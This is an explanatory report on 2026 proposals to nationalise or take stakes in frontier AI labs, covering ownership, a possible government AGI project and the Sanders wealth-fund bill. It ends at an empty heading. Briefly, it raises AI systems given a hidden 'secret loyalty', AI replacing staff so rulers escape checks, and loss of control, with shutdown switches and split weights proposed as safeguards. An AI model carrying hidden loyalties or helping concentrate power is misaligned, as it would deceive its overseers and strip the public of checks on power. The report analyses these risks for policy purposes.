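# Nationalising frontier AI: the risk of concentrated power and the political obstacles

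## What it would mean to nationalise frontier AI

Nationalisation is the transfer of a private company or industry into state ownership. Governments have nationalised railways, mines, steelworks, banks and oil fields, usually compensating the shareholders but sometimes taking the assets without payment. Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The proposal to nationalise it concerns the small group of companies that train these models, known as frontier labs. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

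In debates about AI, "nationalisation" means more than state ownership. Politicians and commentators use the word for a complete takeover, a government shareholding, a merger of all the labs into one state-run programme, and government orders and contracts that leave ownership unchanged. A person can reasonably want one of these and fear another, so it helps to know what a state could take over and who has it now.

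### What a frontier lab needs

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute. Data is the text, images and other material that a model learns from. Algorithms are the methods and code that turn the data into a working model. Compute is the chips and data centres used to train and run the model. Skilled people have to produce and combine all three, and their ideas can matter as much as the hardware. For example, the researchers who invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used about as much data and compute as earlier work had.

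Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run many copies of the model at once.

A government could seize some of these things much more easily than others. Data, algorithms and weights are easy to copy, and one user's copy takes nothing away from another's. Chips are physical objects, and a large training run is hard to hide because it often needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. Sastry and colleagues add that the owner of the chips can exclude other users, that officials can measure computing power, and that a few firms dominate key steps in making the chips. Staff are harder to keep because they can resign. A government that seized a lab's data centres and weights would have a working model, but it would struggle to build the next one if the engineers left.

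A government that bought Anthropic outright would also take on very large financial obligations. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts the company's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic's stock market debut that November, together with a private share sale, raised about $117 billion after fees, enough to cover the first year's payments but only about an eighth of the total. Figures from an earlier filing, in October, are lower but still very large, and they do not all count the same things. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, reported $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the compute commitments at roughly $800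 billion.

### Who owns the leading labs in late 2026

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the company reorganised in October 2025 into a public benefit corporation, a form of business that has to pursue a stated mission as well as profit. At that point the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can replace any of them at any time.

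OpenAI's shares do not yet trade on a stock exchange. The company filed confidential paperwork in June 2026 for an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of shares to the general public (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a September interview that it would not rush (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). By 1 December the expected date had moved to the first half of 2027. Meanwhile, OpenAI was seeking up to $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026). In September it had hoped to raise more at a higher valuation.

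Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, completed its IPO on 20 November 2026 at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). Amazon owns 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, but their shares carry no vote on general matters. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds one special share with 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits. The general vote fills three of the seven board seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees choose their own successors, fills the other four. Zinner takes this to mean that the founders cannot elect the whole board. Mowshowitz has less confidence in the trust, and reads the October filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule it.

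Alphabet, Google's listed parent company, owns Google DeepMind outright. Elon Musk controls both the lab xAI and the space company SpaceX, which by June 2026 was pitching itself to investors as an AI-focused business.

The labs have overlapping owners. Google owns more than an eighth of Anthropic as well as a lab that competes with it. Microsoft, the largest single outside investor in OpenAI at the 2025 reorganisation, bought Anthropic shares in November 2026, as did chipmakers that supply Anthropic, such as Nvidia and AMD.

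### Ownership, direction, number and access

Nationalisation raises four separate questions: who owns the company, who directs its work, how many separate projects there are, and who may use the best models. Much of the confusion about nationalisation comes from treating these as one question.

Ownership determines who receives the profits and who bears the losses. Direction covers the decisions that people outside the company care about most, such as which models to train, how to test them and which customers to refuse. Owners usually direct a company, but at the frontier labs ownership and direction can be largely separate. Amazon owns a seventh of Anthropic but has no general vote, while the founders' special share carries a majority of the vote and no profits. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI's stock but appoints the whole board.

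A government could be on either side of that divide. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a Cato Institute estimate that the Trump administration already holds stakes in roughly 20 private companies. Some of these are ordinary shares, some are warrants (rights to buy shares later at a set price), and some are "golden" shares, which typically let the holder veto certain decisions however little of the company it owns.

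Nationalisation is also distinct from centralisation, which means merging several AI projects into one, whoever owns the result. A state could buy three labs and leave them to compete, and two private labs could merge without state help.

Access can change without anything else changing. A state-owned lab could sell its models to anyone, and a private lab could keep its best model for its own staff or for one intelligence agency. An executive order of June 2026 asked American companies to voluntarily submit advanced models for a 30-day government review before public release. The order affects when the public gets a model but doesn't change who owns the company.

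The table sets out how the main forms of government control usually answer the four questions.

| Form of control | Who owns the company? | Who directs its work? | How many projects? | Who may use the best models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full nationalisation** | The state | Officials, or managers they appoint | One or several, as the state prefers | The state decides |
| **Equity stake** | The state and private investors together | Existing managers, unless the state's shares carry votes, vetoes or board seats | No change | The company decides |
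| **Single government project** | The state, or companies working under contract to it | The state | One | The state decides, and may restrict use to its own agencies |
| **Seizure or rationing of compute** | Private investors keep the company; in a seizure the state takes the chips | The company, within the compute it can get | As many as the state supplies with enough chips | Largely whoever the state allows enough chips to run them |
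| **Soft nationalisation** | Private investors | The company, within limits that the state sets | Usually no change | The company, except where the state forbids or reserves a use |

Equity stakes vary the most in how much control they give a government. A government with 5% of the shares and no votes is a passive investor, while one with half the shares and seats on the board may be able to run the company, which differs little from full nationalisation.

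A government that controls compute can influence AI labs indirectly. By deciding who gets chips, it can slow one lab, favour another or push several into a joint effort without taking ownership of any of them. Sastry and colleagues discuss options of this kind, including a shared AI "megaproject", without recommending any particular one. They also note that some specialised models with dangerous abilities need little compute, so rationing it would miss them.

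Soft nationalisation is the hardest form to define. The state gains control of a company through contracts, orders, rules or pressure, without owning it. Ordinary regulation also gives the state some control, so the difference is one of degree. A reasonable test is how many of its main decisions the company could still make against the government's wishes. One American instrument is the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Another is the government's influence as a customer, which mattered in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models.

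### Why control of AI could matter more than control of steel

Critics of these arrangements worry most about power concentration, in which the ability to decide and coerce shifts to fewer people and fewer others can check them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes it as AI capabilities coming under the control of fewer actors. The paper classes it as a systemic risk, one that arises from how AI fits into society and can do harm even if every AI system works as intended.

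The fuller definition includes checks because counting actors is not quite enough to measure how concentrated power is. Three legally separate labs offer little protection against a president if they all take orders from that president. A single public lab that answers to a legislature, courts and independent inspectors might leave power more widely spread than three private labs whose founders answer to hardly anyone. Power is already unevenly spread, since a handful of people make most of the important decisions about frontier AI.

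A government that owns a railway or a steelworks gains revenue, jobs to hand out and some leverage over the people who depend on the industry, but it still needs the public's help to rule. Trains need drivers and signallers, who can strike. A later government can also sell the industry to private owners, as British governments did with most of the steel industry in the 1950s and the railways in the 1990s.

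Rulers have always needed many soldiers, officials and tax collectors to carry out their decisions, and any of them can refuse, stall or leak. In March 1920 the leaders of the Kapp Putsch occupied Berlin with troops and declared a new German government. Senior civil servants refused to work for it, a general strike shut down the city, and the putsch collapsed within days.

Sufficiently capable AI could remove that obstacle by letting the government carry on even if its staff walked out. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work, could draft regulations, read intercepted messages, run a tax office and plan military operations. With drones and robots, it could also do part of the soldiers' work.

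The replacements would also be more alike than the staff of any civil service. Thousands of copies can run from the same weights, so whoever shapes the weights shapes how they all behave. A developer or an official might even give an AI system a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group, which nobody could do with a steelworks.

This argument is stronger the more AI replaces people, but even partial replacement would matter. A ruler who needs one loyal official where fifty used to work has fewer people to persuade and fewer who might object. Physical force will probably be slower to automate than office work, because it needs machines as well as software.

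The argument applies equally to a company executive who controls such systems, so both supporters and opponents of nationalisation can use it. Grey and Segerie include a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove among the outcomes from which humanity might never recover. Sastry and colleagues are broadly sympathetic to public control of compute, but they list concentration of power among its risks.

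### The question in 2026

Nationalisation became a practical question in June 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed moving half the stock of the largest AI firms into a public fund, and three days later President Trump said the government might take stakes in AI companies. By July, OpenAI was in early talks about giving the government a 5% stake, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026).

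Views on nationalisation only partly follow the divide between left and right. Some people want a single government-led project for security or safety reasons. Sanders and others want public ownership so that the public shares in the wealth. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, is among those who fear that nationalisation would fuse corporate and state power. Others expect governments to end up controlling the labs without owning them.

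## The case for a single government-led project

The security and safety case for government control reached a wide audience in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted in the chapter *IV. The Project* that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the mood in Washington to darken around 2026 or 2027. The leading labs would then merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

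Aschenbrenner was mainly forecasting a government project, though he also thought it was the only sane option. He thought full nationalisation was possible but expected something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the labs, the cloud companies and the government.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) listed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI first among its ten most important proposals to Congress. All 12 commissioners approved the report. They asked Congress to fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to have the defence secretary give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority for defence orders, which suppliers must fill before any others. Neither measure would transfer ownership of a company or address safety.

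Two years later Congress has set up no such programme, and the leading labs are still separate companies funded by private investors. Officials have adopted the language more readily than the policy. Energy secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025 (Gibbons, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026). In October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). It is a task force that will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, not a project to build AGI (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

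So Aschenbrenner predicted Washington's mood more accurately than he predicted the merger. A president who puts an intelligence chief in charge of AI policy is treating AI at least partly as a security matter. The forecast runs to 2028, so the project could still appear. In a passage that Axios quoted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), he also predicted that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed, but outsiders can't easily tell whether he was right, since good spies leave few traces and a lab has little reason to disclose a theft.

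### Why supporters think companies cannot do it alone

The argument starts from military power. Aschenbrenner expects AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) because AI systems would take over AI research and build better successors, a process known as an intelligence explosion. A lead of a few months might then decide a war. He thinks the entire American arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s, and that rivals might have drone swarms that could destroy nuclear weapons before anyone could launch them.

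Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *AGI and World Government* (2026) that the board of the first AGI project would by default have the final say over what its AI systems are trained to do. After a large enough intelligence explosion, those systems could overpower every other institution, and the project would become a world government in practice. This depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and how far the project can manage without outside suppliers. If progress hits bottlenecks or competitors soon catch up, the first project gains much less power. Nuclear weapons might also limit its power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists a superintelligence that cannot stop a rival from striking back as one way a national project could fail.

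Supporters say that if the stakes are anywhere near this high, no chief executive should be in command. Aschenbrenner asks readers to imagine Elon Musk with the final say over the nuclear arsenal. He argues that courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for centuries, whereas the labs' special governance structures failed their first test. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. Gibbons agrees that lab heads make decisions alone that could eventually harm millions of people. But an American president can also order a nuclear launch alone, and Gibbons cites polling in which most Americans are uncomfortable with that. Critics mainly object that copying the nuclear chain of command would mean relying on one politician instead of several executives.

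Supporters also doubt that companies can keep a powerful model out of foreign hands. The research organisation RAND grades the protection of model weights on a scale of one to five. Level three would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but keeping out a determined state takes level four or five. Belfield (2024) reports in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no AI company had reached level three by 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at major labs assume China has already got into the labs. His account is second-hand, but it is consistent with the companies' low security levels.

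Competition discourages the labs from improving their security, because strict measures slow research. Belfield writes that the higher security levels would involve intrusive vetting, limits on foreign travel, bans on personal devices, and work in small windowless rooms. Some staff would leave. A company acting alone might also break the law, since American employers generally cannot exclude non-citizens unless the government requires it.

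A government project would not start out secure either. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that data centres built from existing parts could contain Chinese sabotage or surveillance devices. Most AI chips are fabricated and packaged in Taiwan, and moving the supply chain to the United States would take years.

On safety, supporters criticise the labs' incentives more than their character. A lab that delays a model to test it loses customers to a lab that doesn't. Aschenbrenner argues that several labs could slow down only if they all agreed to, and he doubts that regulation would work fast enough during an intelligence explosion. Officials might have to decide whether to postpone a training run for three months because of ambiguous safety results, just as intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the current model. He admits he is not confident that a government project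 would handle this competently, but he is confident that start-ups would do worse.

The last step is to pool compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three American labs each have 30 units of compute and a Chinese rival has 20. Each American lab has one and a half times as much as the rival, but if one pauses for three months, the other two will overtake it. A merged project would have 90 units, four and a half times the rival's total, and no domestic competitor, so it could pause to study a worrying result and still be ahead.

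This is the only step that needs a merger, because a government could guard several labs or impose safety rules on all of them without combining them. The benefit also depends on leaders willing to use the lead to be cautious, but the Commission recommended a programme dedicated to "racing". Barnett and Scher accept that centralisation could create breathing room, but they warn that an American project might push China into an arms race or into sabotage.

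### How a project would work

A government could nationalise the existing developers, partner with them or build its own lab. Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit focused on extinction risk from AI, describe these options without endorsing any. They add that a project could begin as a partnership and later turn into full nationalisation, for example if the government decided to seek military dominance.

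Whatever its form, a single project has to stop other companies from training rival models. It might do this without a ban or a takeover. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, explains how the government could use the Defense Production Act instead. The Act lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts and control the distribution of supplies that the work requires. If the government claimed enough of the advanced chips and data-centre capacity, private labs would keep their staff and existing models but could not train a new frontier model. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a literal reading of the Act seems to allow this, but that experts dispute whether it would work in practice, especially without support from Congress or the courts.

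Belfield's version is slower and relies more on consent. The United States and allied democracies would form a partnership with the leading companies and order the next generation of AI chips in advance. They would use the chips for a pilot training run and decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger one. If the pilot went well, chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, perhaps exclusively for a set period. Everyone else could buy them once the project had moved on to the next generation. Private labs could still build smaller models or adapt the project's models, but they would have to join the project to work at the frontier.

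A centralised project would need someone with the authority to stop work. Hastings-Woodhouse considers how to make such a project less dangerous, but takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AI development. In this design, Congress would create a board of technical experts with legal power to approve or refuse each major training run. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Teams would report at fixed intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed an ability listed as dangerous.

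For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system American agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president to imminent threats. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A fast warning helps only if the recipient is prepared to act on it, so the design depends heavily on the board's independence.

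The proposals differ most over whether the United States should act alone. Belfield ranks private development, a purely national project and a US-led allied project on seven desirable properties, with 1 as the best score:

| Property | Private companies | National project | Allied project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to start a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
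| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These are Belfield's judgements, not measurements. The national project comes last on three of the seven properties, including resistance to misuse, even though the paper is sympathetic to state involvement. Belfield reasons that a secret attack, or a turn against democracy at home, is harder to organise when several governments and companies would have to go along with it. The allied project's weakness is that it would be hard to start.

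Belfield models the project on the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin leads the work and allied governments share the cost in return for graded access. The F-35 programme is notorious for delays and overspending. The US government would make the final decisions in the AI project, and the allies' protection would be their right to object or leave. Losing them would hurt the project, because the Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes essential chipmaking machines, and Taiwan is home to TSMC, the most important manufacturer of advanced chips.

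Forethought would give the allies formal votes. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), it borrows from Intelsat, which the United States and its partners founded in the 1960s to run a global satellite communications system. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and contract development to one or more existing labs.

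The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to win any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions, such as what values to train into the AI or whether to release the weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to persuade five other founders. The others could not overrule it, since they would have at most 48% of the votes. To stop the United States from taking over, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights and have access to switches that shut down the data centres.

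The project would also fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. That would bring AGI sooner, which Forethought accepts in exchange for a lead big enough to allow pauses. The arrangement would be temporary, with a permanent one due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

Forethought gives two main reasons for putting governments in charge. The first is that corporate governance was not designed or tested for holding political power. The second is that a government would probably seize a private AGI project anyway, in a hurry and without involving its allies. Forethought holds these views tentatively, and published both notes as work in progress that it did not plan to continue. The argument in *AGI and World Government* covers only the scenario in which the first AGI project comes to rule the world.

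Barnett and Scher reject the national project. They think it carries a low risk of misuse by outsiders but high risks of war, lasting authoritarian rule and loss of control over the AI. They would prefer governments to build the means to halt frontier development worldwide. However, they see one advantage in centralisation, which is that a government would have fewer developers to stop if it wanted a halt.

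### How well the Manhattan Project comparison holds up

Aschenbrenner uses the early history of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, to explain why a government might act late and then very quickly. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the bomb in 1939, but the committee that followed achieved little, and the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000. The full-scale effort began only in December 1941.

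Fermi needed the government's money because few others would pay for the work, whereas frontier labs have investors. Barnett and Scher estimate that the Manhattan Project cost about half a percent of American GDP at its peak. The same share of a roughly $30 trillion economy would be $150 billion a year, only about twice what Anthropic alone has to pay in the twelve months after September 2026. A government that took over several labs would need to match their spending or persuade private investors to continue it.

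In the 1940s the government assembled physicists from universities and built an industry that did not yet exist, whereas today's AI experts work for a few companies. Nearly all the leading teams trace their origins to Google DeepMind or OpenAI, as the economist Sebastien Laye wrote in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025). Laye also described a workshop at which six professional forecasters and five AI policy experts saw advantages in state leadership, especially for security, but doubted that officials could directly manage such specialised and dispersed researchers.

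A government AI project would be harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project was. AI labs have spent years publishing research and selling models, so much of the basic science would already be public. Even the Manhattan Project did not stay fully secret, because the Soviet Union learned about the bomb from several spies, of whom Klaus Fuchs was perhaps the most important. Roosevelt's administration also hid the project's funding from Congress, the Cabinet and the vice president, according to Belfield. Aschenbrenner does not want to repeat that concealment, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the new project's key officials.

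History also gives allies reason to be wary of a joint project. Aschenbrenner's model is the Quebec Agreement, a secret wartime pact in which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their nuclear efforts and agreed not to use the bomb without each other's consent. But Belfield notes that Britain and Canada had no part in the project's decisions, and that the United States denied them the bomb after the war. An ally might reasonably want a stronger guarantee than a promise, which Forethought's split weights and shutdown switches are meant to provide.

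AI also differs from the atomic bomb as a product. The bomb had one use and one buyer, whereas Forethought expects AGI to be mainly commercial. Gibbons adds that AI models, unlike nuclear weapons, can be released to the public, and that much of the danger comes from malicious people using them after release. A state monopoly could reduce that danger by withholding the best models, but it would also withhold their benefits. Aschenbrenner answers that civilian uses would follow once the emergency had passed, as when Boeing used its experience with military bombers to develop the 707 airliner.

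Laye prefers Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the development of Covid-19 vaccines, as a precedent. The government set goals, coordinated the work and helped pay for it, while companies kept their scientists and made the vaccines. This fits the present AI industry much better than the Manhattan Project. But Warp Speed backed several competing vaccine makers, so it is a precedent for government direction but not for merging the labs.

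## The case for public ownership of AI companies

Aschenbrenner and others who favour a single project want the government in charge because they fear a rival state or a careless company. Supporters of public ownership worry more about who gets the money from AI and who can say no to the people building it. Many of them would accept several competing labs selling ordinary commercial products, provided the public owned a large part of the companies.

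### Why the public might have a claim

Senator Bernie Sanders bases his case for public ownership on where AI came from. Labs trained their models on books, songs, journalism, computer code and conversations, mostly without asking or paying the people who produced them. "AI was not created out of thin air," Sanders said in a June 2026 press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. He regards AI as a public resource and argues that the public should share in the wealth it generates, as Alaskans share in the income from their state's oil.

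Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out a weakness in the comparison with oil (reported by Leddy in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity'*). The funds in Alaska and Norway hold revenue from resources that those governments already owned or controlled. AI companies belong to private shareholders. Nearly every business also draws on shared knowledge, and few people think that entitles the public to half of it. And if the claim rests on the knowledge of all humanity, it is odd that only Americans would be paid. The argument from shared knowledge supports some public return, but not a particular amount.

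A second argument concerns jobs and doesn't depend on who wrote the training data. If AI does more of the work, more income will go to the owners of AI companies and less to employees. If the public owned part of those companies, people would get some of that income back. Two law professors, Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, suggested that AI companies pay tax in shares, partly to cover the costs of mass layoffs. Sanders's bill builds on their work, according to *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms* (Avi-Yonah, 2026). A tax in shares captures part of a lab's value at once, whereas a tax on profits raises little from a lab that loses money, even if investors value it at a trillion dollars.

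Sanders also wants the public to be able to stop some AI developments. He told reporters that the decisions of public commissioners "will be accountable to the public, which we do not have right now", according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. Congress could restrain the labs by law without owning shares. The best reason for ownership as well is probably that company directors see plans before a launch and can object months or years before Congress could pass a law.

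### How the Sanders bill would work

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. Its main measure is a one-time tax that large AI companies would pay in newly issued shares, giving the government 50% of their stock. A company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 to the government, and an investor who had owned 10% of the company would then own 5%.

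The company would hand over shares of every class in proportion, which matters at labs with unusual voting rules. At Anthropic, the government would presumably receive a special share matching the founders', leaving the founders with about a quarter of the general vote instead of just over half. The company would have to issue the shares regardless of its bylaws. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*, a critical analysis, points out that this would override the board or shareholder votes that new shares normally need.

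"One-time" is slightly misleading, because the tax also applies to later share issues. For each share that a company gave to an employee or sold to an investor, it would owe the government another. If OpenAI raised $20 billion from private investors, it would have to give the government as many shares as the investors bought, for free, so its existing owners would give up roughly twice as much of the company for the same money. That would be a serious drawback for labs that rely on outside investors to pay for compute.

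**Which companies would pay.** The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI. Receipts are income before costs, so a company could owe the tax while making a loss. The bill covers AI data centres, the chips and other hardware that go into them, advanced robotics, and the development or sale of models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. It therefore includes chipmakers such as Nvidia as well as the labs. A company that underpaid would owe 60% of its stock instead of 50%. Moving its headquarters abroad would generally not exempt a company if its managers and much of its business stayed in the United States.

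**Separating AI from other businesses.** A company with other businesses would have 90 days to split off its AI business, and the tax would then fall only on that part. Alphabet, for example, would have to split off Google DeepMind. Ninety days would be very little time to divide a company of that size. The AI company could not share directors with a non-AI company, form joint ventures with one, or belong to one. Read literally, the last condition might also force Amazon to sell its stake in Anthropic, although it is unclear whether the bill covers minority holdings.

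The shares would go into a fund run by an Independent Commission for Democratic AI within the Treasury. The president would nominate its seven members and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party. They would serve for five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Courts would have to decide whether this limit on removal is constitutional.

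According to the bill's official summary, the nominees come from "a list of bipartisan names provided by Congress". Under the bill itself, the Senate majority leader draws up the lists for four seats and the Speaker of the House draws up the lists for the other three. Senior members of the minority party must be consulted on five of the seats but do not draw up any lists. A party that held the White House and both chambers could therefore choose all seven commissioners, as long as three of them were independents or agreeable members of another party.

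**Votes and board seats.** The commission would cast the fund's votes and put as many directors as it could on each company's board. Its goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, in no order of priority. The directors it appointed could pursue these goals even at the other shareholders' expense, and nobody could sue them for it. The commission would publish its votes at least once a quarter.

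With half the votes, the commission could block any proposal that needs a majority but could not pass one alone. At a listed company, though, it would probably win most contested votes, because many small shareholders never vote.

One clause bars the commission from using its votes in ways that coordinate the competitive conduct of rival companies, which could limit what it does about safety. Sanders says the public must be able to slow AI down, but a lab that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, which is why supporters of a single project want to merge the labs. If the commission voted for the same pause at OpenAI and Anthropic, a court might well find that it had coordinated their competitive conduct.

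Libertarian critics think the bill is much more than a tax. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) calls it an entirely new regulatory regime for the tech industry. That description is fair, though supporters would see the regulation as a benefit. (Despite the article's title, the payment would be about $1,000 a year.)

### What the payout would be worth

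Sanders's office estimates that the fund would start with $7 trillion in shares. Most of that would have to come from chipmakers and large technology companies, because half of OpenAI, valued at $852 billion in March 2026, would be worth only $426 billion. The bill would allow Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average value each year, minus running costs. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or roughly $1,030 for each of about 340 million people.

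Nobody would have a right to that money. Congress would have to approve the spending every year, and could fund health care, education or housing instead of sending cheques.

The companies would also have to produce the cash. Sanders told reporters that it would come from shareholder dividends, and the bill does not require the fund to sell shares to make payments. But a company that pays a dividend to the fund has to pay the same amount per share to its other shareholders. To give the fund $350 billion, the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year. Lichtenberg cites internal OpenAI documents that project a loss of $14 billion for 2026. Chipmakers and the big cloud companies are profitable, but they are spending heavily on new data centres and factories. Unless the companies paid out much more, either the early cheques would be far smaller than $1,030 or Congress would have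 to find the money elsewhere.

If valuations halved, the fund would be worth $3.5 trillion and the payout would fall to $175 billion, or about $515 each. The payout would fall gradually because the bill uses the average of the fund's month-end values. If prices halved midway through the year, that year's payment would be about $770 each.

Sanders argues that the public would lose nothing in a crash. *'Make AI work for ordinary people'* (Munis, 2026) quotes him as saying of the stock, "We're not buying it. We're getting it." That is true of the Treasury, which would have paid nothing, and the bill forbids using the fund to bail out AI companies. But people who relied on $1,030 would still lose half of it. Many Americans also own technology shares through pension funds, and the tax itself would reduce the value of those savings.

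Shares have one advantage as insurance against job losses. If valuations fell because AI was less useful than investors had hoped, fewer people would lose their jobs and need the money. The insurance would fail if AI replaced workers while competition kept the companies' profits low, because people would lose both wages and dividends.

### Smaller stakes and a tax instead

President Trump was much vaguer than Sanders about government stakes in AI companies. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters on 5 June. He spoke of giving "pieces" of the companies to the American public, but did not specify a percentage or say whether the government would vote its shares. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, government-backed investment accounts for children. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, preferred a sovereign wealth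 fund, according to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes*.

Sam Altman had offered the administration a stake in OpenAI the year before a version of the proposal became public in July 2026. Under that version, OpenAI would donate 5% of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion at the March valuation, to a fund modelled on Alaska's, and other leading American labs would also give 5%. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) notes that nobody had settled what votes the shares would carry or who would run the fund. If the fund paid out 5% a year, OpenAI's shares would provide about $6 a year for each American. Altman told Senator Sanders in a June meeting that he supported public equity in AI companies but not a 50% stake.

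An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic called the offer a "political move" to win favour with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*. The White House was restricting the release of OpenAI's newest model at the time, so the company had reason to want a friendlier government.

These talks seem to have made little progress. They were still "conceptual" in July after more than a year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake*, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress. An unnamed source said Anthropic had held no such talks, and Anthropic declined to comment (The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake*). By early December neither OpenAI nor the White House had announced an agreement. OpenAI was by then seeking a $1.25 trillion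 valuation, at which a 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion.

The administration's model is its investment in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the government acquired about 10% of the company for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting CHIPS Act grants into shares. It took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. By July 2026 the shares had risen nearly 400%, during a broad rally in chip stocks.

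That is an excellent return, but the government gave up other rights to get it. Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) reports that the deal removed terms from an earlier $2.2 billion grant to Intel that had allowed officials to reclaim money or share in profits under certain conditions. Intel also received public money for its shares, whereas OpenAI has offered to donate its shares.

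Anthropic has explored a tax on the AI sector that would fund a "digital dividend" for Americans without giving the government shares in AI companies, according to a Reuters explainer in the Miami Herald. Its June 2026 policy framework recommends government responses for unemployment rates of 5%, 10% and an "unprecedented" level. The rate was then 4.3%. Sanders cites Anthropic as a supporter of sovereign wealth funds, but the framework lists them as one of several options for the most extreme case, according to Fortune (2026).

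A tax would let the government collect money from AI companies without having to value their shares, run a fund or sit on boards. It would raise little while the companies were unprofitable, unless it fell on sales instead of profits. Congress could also repeal a tax more easily than give back half an industry's stock.

### Turning labs into public agencies

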